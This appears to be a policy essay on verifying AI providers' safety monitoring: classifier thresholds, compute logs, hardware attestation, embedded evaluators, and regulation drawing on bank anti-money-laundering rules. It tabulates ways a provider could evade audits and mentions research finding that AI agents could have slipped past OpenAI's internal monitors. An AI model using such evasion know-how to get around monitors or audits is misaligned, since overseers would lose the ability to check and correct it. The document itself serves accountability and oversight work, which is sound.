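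A commitment proves that the threshold an auditor sees in December is the one the provider wrote down in June. If the provider has to publish a new commitment whenever it changes the threshold, the dates also show whether changes tend to follow audits. But a commitment doesn't prove that the provider ever used the threshold, and proving that requires rerunning past traffic.

A provider could also keep the threshold at 0.2 but retrain its cheap screening classifier to give lower scores, so that fewer exchanges exceed it. The commitment therefore has to cover the classifier's weights and any exceptions for particular customers or products. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a similar commitment for the main model, covering its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token.

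A hash takes almost no computing power to produce. The main burden is on engineers who need to change a threshold quickly during an attack. They could publish the new commitment within minutes, but attackers would then know that something had changed.

### Matching checks to accelerator time

Every expensive check uses accelerator time, so an auditor can check whether the provider used enough to run the checks it reports. In the worked example, 550,000 checks a day at 0.2 cents each cost $1,100. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, that is 550 accelerator-hours, or 23 accelerators running all day. A provider that escalated only 1% of traffic would need about four.

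An auditor could easily see the gap of 19 accelerators in a log that lists each job, but not in a data center's electricity bill. If answering each exchange costs one cent, serving 10 million exchanges a day takes about 2,080 accelerators, so those 19 are less than 1% of the total. Monitoring of agents is easier to verify because, at OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, skipping half of the monitoring would free compute equal to 10% of what the monitored work uses.

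These logs set an upper limit on the number of checks, but they don't show that the provider ran them on the right exchanges. A provider could label other work as safety checks, or run the classifier on meaningless text at night, when using otherwise idle accelerators costs little more than the electricity. The auditor can make this harder by comparing the tokens processed in each job with the lengths of the escalated exchanges in the sealed records. The logs can't help verify an activation probe, because it uses too little compute to notice.

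Different kinds of cheating leave traces in different places:

| What the provider does | Test requests | Sealed records | Accelerator logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold for everyone | More misses | High scores with no check | Too little time on checks |
| Raises it for everyone except suspected auditors | Nothing unusual | High scores with no check | Too little time on checks |
| Replaces the expensive check with a smaller model | Perhaps more misses | Scores that a rerun can't reproduce | Too little time per check |
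| Leaves a product out of its records | Planted requests missing from the records | Nothing unusual | More work than the records explain |

Anthropic has taken a step toward publishing the necessary numbers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and how well it oversees its agents, and says that outside evaluators will monitor such metrics. These measurements concern AI development inside the company, so an audit of customer safeguards would need a separate figure for the compute used to check customers' exchanges.

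### Proof that a given model ran

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. These chips can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies which program and model they ran. This gives an auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's logs.

Two papers describe ways to verify safety checks as well as answers. In *KNOX* (2026), a signed record ties a model's weights to its input and output, so nobody can secretly replace a model that judges other models' work. Another record shows that an AI agent used a tool only after every applicable guard had approved the action. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes an attestation that a particular monitor produced a verdict on a particular output. Unlike tests for model substitution, these methods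 work on safeguards that users never see.

The overhead seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected chip processed about 3% fewer tokens per second, and replies took 16% longer to start. With one request at a time, it processed 15% fewer tokens per second. If the 3% applied to the provider in the worked example, protecting the expensive check would take less than one extra accelerator, while protecting a probe would take about 60, because the provider would have to protect the model whose activations the probe reads.

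Auditors would then have to trust the chipmaker's keys and software instead of the provider's word. Song adds that the method works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. An attestation also covers only work done on the attested chip, so a provider could send some exchanges to unprotected machines. If every reply had to carry a signed certificate, users could notice when one was missing. But the certificate would have to hide whether the provider had escalated the exchange, or attackers could use it to learn the threshold.

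A cryptographic proof doesn't require a trusted chip. In Song's system, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model, then serves requests as usual while software records intermediate results. After each reply, the provider commits to those results and proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct. Anyone can verify the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the model's weights or hidden instructions.

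In Song's tests, verifying a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but producing one took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. If the expensive check used a model that small, proving all 550,000 checks a day would require nearly 2,900 GPUs, compared with 23 accelerators to run the checks themselves. Proving 1,000 checks a day, chosen at random after the provider had sealed its records, would require about five GPUs.

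At Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. The first version also does not cover separate classifiers, but a provider could include one by giving it its own commitment.

Song's proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not when it did the work. This is a bigger problem for safeguards than for checking which model ran. The proof is enough to deter a company from running a cheaper model to save money, because producing the record later costs at least as much as running the right model in the first place. But a provider of safeguards could answer every user immediately, run the expensive checks overnight and then correctly prove that it had run them all, even though the harmful replies had already gone out. Sealing the records every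 minute instead of every day would make this much harder.

### Coverage and embedded evaluators

Auditors can't plant requests among the tasks that a company's own agents do, so someone has to examine that traffic from inside the company. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, did this at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. They had access to OpenAI's code and its monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

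*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic through the Responses API, an interface for software, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. The figure for internal Codex traffic was 99.2%. The width of the Responses API range suggests that coverage is hard to measure even for someone who can read the code.

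Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for longer periods, try to verify or disprove them. monika_j and Hobbhahn suggest six claims about monitoring. The first is that a developer runs monitors in all its internal deployment contexts. An evaluator can disprove this by finding one context without a monitor, which is often easier than estimating what percentage is monitored.

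For customers' traffic, a company might similarly claim that the cheap screen scores every exchange in every product, and that the expensive check runs on every exchange that scores above the committed threshold. To test this claim, an embedded evaluator could compare a list of all the company's products with the safeguards' settings, trace a few exchanges through the system, and ask engineers about exceptions.

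Embedded evaluation had only just begun by late 2026. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The four areas they listed do not include coverage of customers' exchanges. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in total. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

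A provider can also change its behavior more easily after a short assessment. If evaluators visit for three weeks a year, nobody from outside is checking during the other 49. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends starting with internal agent monitoring, internal security controls and model alignment.

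### Users' privacy

Customers' conversations can contain medical problems or company secrets, and customers who agreed to let a provider process this information may not want an auditor to read it. Many audits don't require anyone to read the conversations. To verify a threshold, for example, a program inside the provider's systems can rerun the classifiers and give the auditor only the number of mismatches. If the provider uses attested hardware, the auditor could also confirm that this program was the one that ran.

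Estimating how many harmful exchanges get through is more intrusive, because a person or a very capable model has to judge what users wrote. Asking for volunteers would protect privacy but show little about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to volunteer. A better compromise is to have an automated reviewer read a random sample and show a person only the exchanges it flags, with names and account details removed. Some innocent users' conversations would still reach a human reader, so the provider should tell customers about this in advance.

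### Data that the provider doesn't keep

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider deletes the text an auditor would need for a rerun. Before deleting it, the provider could save the score, the classifier version and a note of whether the expensive check ran. Nobody could verify those entries later if they came only from the provider's software, but an attestation from the chip would make them much harder to fake. Alternatively, the auditor's program could rerun a random sample of exchanges as they arrive and keep only the results.

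A bank that keeps its own copies of its exchanges could give an auditor a sample, and the auditor could check the text against hashes in the provider's records to confirm that the bank had not altered it. The bank might leave out its own employees' misconduct, so the auditor should choose the sample. Contracts might need new wording to let the provider keep even scores and hashes. The auditor could also send test requests from an account with zero retention, which requires no stored customer data.

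### Auditors who need the provider's permission

An evaluator invited into a company may hold back criticism to be invited again, and the company can limit what the public learns. Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026) reports that the METR and Redwood researchers used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site. They wrote a 61-page internal report but had agreed to publish only a summary and to let OpenAI remove sensitive details. IT之家's *外部评估人员发现OpenAI内部监控系统漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that they had no right to describe what OpenAI removed.

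Some secrecy is reasonable, but Apollo Research negotiated permission to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work on its pilot. This partly remedies the secrecy, because readers can at least tell whether the evaluators found nothing wrong or were unable to look.

Changing who selects and pays the auditor may do more to make audits accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Auditors hired by the factories they inspected commonly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and double-checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but few evaluators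 have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked with the companies before.

Auditors can also use several forms of access in case a provider withdraws one. A provider that ends an embedded evaluation can't easily stop test requests from accounts it doesn't recognize, and it can't take back commitments it has already published. It can still refuse to open its records unless someone has the legal power to demand them.

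## What regulators could require

Outside auditors need a provider's consent to see its records unless a law requires access. A law could go further and set how much providers must spend on safeguards or how well the safeguards must work. A provider that wants to save money will do whatever the rule measures, so these rules differ mainly in the behavior they reward.

| Rule | What it rewards | A cheap way to comply |
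|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute | Spending on checks | Run a wasteful classifier |
| Minimum recall and maximum false alarms | Doing well on the test | Train on cases like those in the test |
| Disclosure with audit | Measuring and reporting accurately | Publish poor figures and change nothing |

### A minimum share of compute

A law could require providers to use, for example, at least 5% as much compute on safeguards as on the traffic those safeguards cover. An auditor could check this from accelerator logs, and no provider could undercut its rivals by skipping safeguards.

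A 5% floor would penalize Anthropic for designing better safeguards. The original Constitutional Classifiers would pass because they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to Sharma and colleagues. The later system with an activation probe would fail because it adds only about 0.8%, by the estimate given earlier. That system was the cheapest of the four that Cunningham and colleagues compared and had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, though the counts were small.

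To reach 5%, Anthropic could escalate about a third of its traffic instead of 5.5%. That would probably catch some additional harm, but in the worked example, going from 10% to 34% would catch at most two more harmful exchanges a day, at a cost of at least $8,400 each, including false alarms. Anthropic could also meet the floor by replacing its classifier with a larger one that produced the same results. Either way, it would have little reason to develop a cheaper check.

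The law would also have to say what the 5% is a percentage of. OpenAI's estimate of 20% is a share of the inference compute it monitors, which may leave out most of a company's compute. If the floor applied to the whole company, a provider could meet it by monitoring its own agents closely and its customers' requests hardly at all.

### A standard for results

A law could instead require safeguards to catch at least 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly block no more than one harmless exchange in 1,000. A provider would then benefit from any method that caught more harm for less money. The law would need both numbers, because a provider could meet the 90% requirement by blocking everything.

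Whether a provider passes depends on who writes the test. The screen in the earlier example, which catches 95% of familiar attacks and 30% of unfamiliar ones, would catch only 62.5% in a test where half of the attacks were unfamiliar. Results from real tests can differ by as much. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases in its own difficult test set, while SecureBio found before the release that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts. The tests measured somewhat different things, but if regulators set a 90% standard without naming the test, OpenAI could choose the one it passed.

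Social media companies already report recall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports that eight large platforms filed on a common template. X reported recall of 98.65% for its automated moderation, Facebook 52%, and YouTube 0.15% for content from users. X's moderation is unlikely to be 600 times better than YouTube's, so the companies probably measured recall against different sets of content.

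YouTube also reported that the same moderation was 98.9% accurate. When harm is rare, a system can be accurate by letting almost everything through. In the worked example, a screen that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

A regulator could write the test itself, but providers would soon learn what was in it and train for it. The regulator would then need new attacks every few months, written by people who understand pathogens and hacking. It could instead enforce the standard using recall measured on live traffic, but those measurements are imprecise. In the worked example, a month of random sampling put recall between 90% and 98%. If the legal minimum were 95%, a provider whose true recall was exactly 95% would appear to fail about half the time.

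The right level of recall also depends on how harmful a miss is. In the worked example, 95% recall is the best choice if a miss costs $500, and 98% if it costs $5,000. A single standard would be too strict for scams or too lenient for biological weapons.

### Disclosure with an audit

Under a disclosure rule, the provider chooses its own threshold, so the regulator doesn't need to know the right escalation rate in advance. The provider has to report what its safeguards do and let an auditor verify the figures, which insurers, business customers and courts could also use.

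Escalation and refusal rates, like other counts of what a system did, are weak evidence of whether it was right. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from late 2024, when Meta roughly doubled its actions against nudity and sexual content, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Users may have posted more of it, Meta may have caught more of it, or Meta may have removed more innocent posts. Successful appeals also more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals explain at least part of the increase, but many people never appeal. Davy argues that platforms should publish precision (the share of blocked content that really broke the rules), recall and prevalence.

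A badly designed disclosure rule can punish the providers that look hardest for misses. Suppose one provider reviews 10,000 random unescalated exchanges, finds no misses, and reports zero. Another reviews 5% of its traffic for a month, finds eight, and reports about five a day. The second looks worse, though it has much better evidence. A regulator can correct this by requiring each provider to report the highest number of misses plausible given its evidence. The first provider would then report an upper limit of 2,835 misses a day, and the second about ten.

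Companies' own reports also need checking. Under the DSA, platforms send the EU a record of each moderation decision as well as a summary report. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn's records for the second half of 2025 contained about 150,000 actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while its summary report listed 4.01 million. Critics have long regarded transparency reports as public relations, and Zornetta (2026) sees the independent audits that the DSA requires of the largest services as an answer to this problem.

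A provider can report its threshold accurately and pass an audit even if the threshold is lenient. Disclosure works better if the provider must also test whether the threshold is too high and justify keeping it, as New York requires of banks.

### How banks test their thresholds

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A bank's software scans transactions cheaply and raises alerts, which investigators examine at much greater expense. The bank has to decide how suspicious a transaction must be to raise an alert, much as an AI provider sets its escalation threshold.

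Suppose the software raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $8,000 in cash in a week. To test this threshold, the bank samples customers who deposited between $8,000 and $9,000. If almost none turn out to be suspicious, it can consider raising the threshold. It also samples customers who deposited between $7,000 and $8,000, whom it would normally ignore. If investigators find many suspicious cases there, the threshold is too high.

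FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts from the six detection rules that produced the most. From 2007, the bank also tested transactions just below the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that about half of those tested over the past year had led to suspicious activity reports. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank kept the limits and stopped the tests in April 2012.

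The caps let the bank employ fewer staff. It had about 30 investigators in 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets, and an employee noted that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels". Managers avoided telling the bank's regulator about the caps. When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

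Thirty more investigators at $150,000 a year each would have cost $22.5 million over five years. The bank and its parent company agreed in 2018 to pay US authorities $613 million, though the penalties also covered other failings. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. With penalties that large, even a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught made the caps more expensive on average than hiring the investigators.

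The U.S. Bank case is a documented example of under-flagging. The bank measured what it was missing, then stopped because the measurements became evidence against it. An AI provider that voluntarily samples its unescalated traffic has the same incentive to stop. A legal duty to run the tests removes that incentive, provided someone checks that the tests continue.

New York's Department of Financial Services imposed such a duty in 2016, in a rule known as Part 504. The text on Justia, a legal database, requires banks to do the following, where applicable:

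- document their detection rules, thresholds and underlying assumptions
- test the monitoring system before and after putting it into use
- keep analyzing whether the thresholds are still suitable
- provide enough funding and qualified staff
- record any part of the system that needs major improvement, with their plans to fix it, and show this record to the department on request

The rule requires the bank to document its choices, but it sets no numerical threshold, detection rate or budget. The board or a senior officer must also certify compliance every year, which gives them a reason to read the documentation.

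The department softened the rule before adopting it. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016) explains that many of the features became mandatory only where applicable, as part of a "reasonably designed" program. The original proposal would also have barred banks from altering their monitoring on the grounds that they lacked the resources to review all the alerts. U.S. Bank had done almost exactly that, but the final rule contains no such ban. A similar ban for AI providers would need an exception for sudden surges in traffic, when a higher threshold may be the only way to keep the service running.

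### Crying wolf

Heavy fines for failing to report money laundering can make a bank report too many transactions. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that monitors a transaction, receives a high or low signal of laundering, and decides whether to report the transaction. The government fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

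In Takáts's notation, α is the share of transactions that are money laundering and δ is the chance that the signal is correct. A transaction with a high signal is laundering with probability

αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

and one with a low signal with probability

α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

If 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, the probability that a transaction is laundering is 1 in 12 after a high signal and 1 in 892 after a low one. Suppose that filing a report costs the bank $50 and that the government discovers half of all unreported laundering. The bank will report a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it is more than $50. This requires a fine above $1,200 after a high signal and above $89,200 after a low one.

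With a fine between those amounts, the bank sends the government useful reports, one in 12 of which concerns real laundering. If the fine is larger, the bank reports everything, and that share falls to one in 100. The government then learns nothing from a report that it didn't already know. It can investigate only so many cases, so more reports can lead to fewer convictions.

Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of false reports. In the model, fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more transactions itself. A bank that didn't report would be more likely to get caught, so a smaller fine would give it the same incentive to report.

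The evidence is mixed. Takáts observes that American fines and reports rose over about ten years while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for other reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Inspectors can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a miss depends only on the outcome. This favors audits over heavy fines, although Gara and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

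Takáts's model applies most directly to laws that would make AI companies report dangerous users to the police. After Tumbler Ridge, a legislature might impose a large fine for every attacker a company had flagged but not reported. If reporting an innocent user cost the company nothing, it would report almost everyone its classifiers flagged, and the police would have trouble finding the few who were dangerous.

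When no authority receives the flags, fining a provider only for misses leads it to refuse more harmless requests. A regulator could discourage this by also fining excessive false alarms, or by making providers refund users they wrongly blocked.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Harmful exchanges are much rarer just below the AI provider's threshold than suspicious transactions were just below U.S. Bank's limits. Half of the transactions the bank tested there led to reports, so a sample of 20 would have revealed the problem. In the worked example, only three of the 450,000 exchanges just below the threshold are harmful. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none, so an AI provider that copied the banks' sample sizes would wrongly conclude that its threshold was fine.

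Banks keep transaction records for years, which is why U.S. Bank could go back and file late reports. An AI provider may delete its conversations, so it would have to run the test before it does.

Timing also differs. A bank usually looks for money laundering after the payment has gone through, and a late report can still help the police recover money or make arrests, but an AI company can't take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them. Part 504 has separate requirements for filters that stop payments to people under sanctions, and those filters are more like checks that hold back an AI reply.

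A chatbot user can also try again more easily than a bank customer. The user can often reword a refused request within seconds, while a customer whose deposit attracts attention may lose the account and face prosecution.

U.S. Bank concealed the caps for years even though bank supervisors could examine it whenever they wanted. Most AI regulators are new and have fewer powers, so they would probably find concealment harder to detect.

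### What present law reaches

As of December 2026, none of the main laws that apply to AI providers in the EU, California or New York requires them to disclose their escalation thresholds or rates as numbers. Only the DSA requires a figure related to estimated misses.

| Law | Thresholds | Escalation rates | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only if the regulator asks | Only if the regulator asks | Only if the regulator asks |
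| EU Digital Services Act | Described in words | No | Recall of automated moderation |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Only in an investigation | Only in an investigation | Only in an investigation |

**The EU AI Act** has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. It lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report describing each model's safeguards and their limitations, but they could probably meet this requirement without giving an escalation rate.

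Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand further information, evaluate models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. It could therefore ask for a threshold or a log of expensive checks. It may not be able to make a provider estimate misses that the provider never tried to count.

The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides the template. Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, and describe how they calculated these figures and what parameters they set. They must also estimate how much prohibited content people see. The template requires recall but doesn't specify how to find the content that the system missed, so companies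 can report figures as different as YouTube's and X's.

OpenAI already reports under the DSA. In the accuracy section of its report for 2024, OpenAI gave no error rate. It said that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but did not give the starting score. The system moderated GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can share, rather than ordinary conversations. For ChatGPT itself, the report covered only terminated accounts and the moderation of particular features. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* again lists ChatGPT among the services covered and adds Sora 1, a video generator.

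Stricter rules will soon apply to part of ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million such users in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks and pay for independent audits every year. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its global revenue.

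How far these duties extend beyond search is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT's chat function, which doesn't always search the web. They think chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The DSA also defines content moderation as action against content that users provide. A user's prompt is such content, but the model's reply may not be, and many safeguards exist to stop the reply.

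The DSA's requirement to report accuracy for each official EU language would help show whether safeguards wrongly block more requests in Hungarian than in English. But it applies to very large online platforms, so it may not bind ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine. Companies that sell models only to other businesses may fall outside the DSA altogether.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks and how the developer manages them. A developer could therefore be penalized for publishing a false escalation rate, but it can avoid that risk by publishing none, because the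 law doesn't specify which measurements the framework must contain.

**New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department wrote Part 504, so the office's staff will have colleagues who have spent years examining how banks set and test alert thresholds.

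**The US Federal Trade Commission** enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency is investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. Its requests reportedly cover safeguards as well as incidents, so the agency could obtain internal figures on thresholds and misses, though these might never become public. If it found that a company had misdescribed its safeguards, it could seek a settlement requiring regular outside assessments, as it has often done in privacy cases. The settlement would bind only that company.

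### A specimen disclosure

A useful report could be short. The sample below uses the worked example, with invented figures for coverage and the outside test. It describes one month of customers' exchanges for one type of risk. A provider would file a separate report on its internal agents.

| Figure | Specimen value | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98% of exchanges | Public total; breakdown by product for the regulator |
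| Escalation threshold | Score of 0.2, with the classifier version | Regulator; public hash |
| Escalation rate | 5.5% | Public |
| Refusal rate | 0.028%, of which 97% were false alarms | Public |
| Estimated misses in covered traffic | 5.4 a day, give or take about 3 | Public |
| Harmful exchanges just below the threshold | 3 a day among 450,000 | Regulator |
| Recall on a new test written by outsiders | 88% of 300 attacks | Public |
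| Overhead, including random reviews | 2.0% of the compute spent on the traffic | Public |

Regulators could require the provider to publish its estimate of misses together with the number of exchanges it reviewed and the rules it used to judge them. Without the sample size, a reader couldn't tell a careful estimate from a guess.

The regulator can use the figure for exchanges just below the threshold to apply the banks' test. Escalating those 450,000 exchanges as well would cost $1,050 per extra catch, including the cost of false alarms. The provider could leave the threshold where it was, but it would have to explain why an extra catch wasn't worth $1,050. That may be reasonable for minor fraud, but it would be very hard to defend for biological weapons.

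Companies will object that publishing thresholds helps attackers, and money laundering is evidence that it can. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Takáts describes how launderers split large deposits to stay below that amount.

An AI threshold is harder to exploit than a dollar limit because an attacker who knows that the threshold is 0.2 usually can't see a request's score, whereas a launderer can count the cash. The breakdown of coverage by product would be more useful to an attacker, because it would show which products the provider doesn't monitor. Frequent updates could also reveal when a provider had raised its threshold.

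The provider can file these details confidentially and publish the rest a few months late. Under Part 504, banks already show their documentation to the department but not to the public. SB 53 lets developers remove sensitive passages from what they publish if they explain the removal and keep the full version for five years.

U.S. Bank's managers kept their caps secret largely by not volunteering information. If the law had required a signed statement of every cap, they would have had to disclose the caps or lie. But if thresholds are filed confidentially, only the regulator can notice a bad one, and a regulator that held every provider's thresholds would be an attractive target for hackers. Providers could instead keep the thresholds on their own premises for inspectors to read, and publish only a hash so that inspectors could detect any later change.
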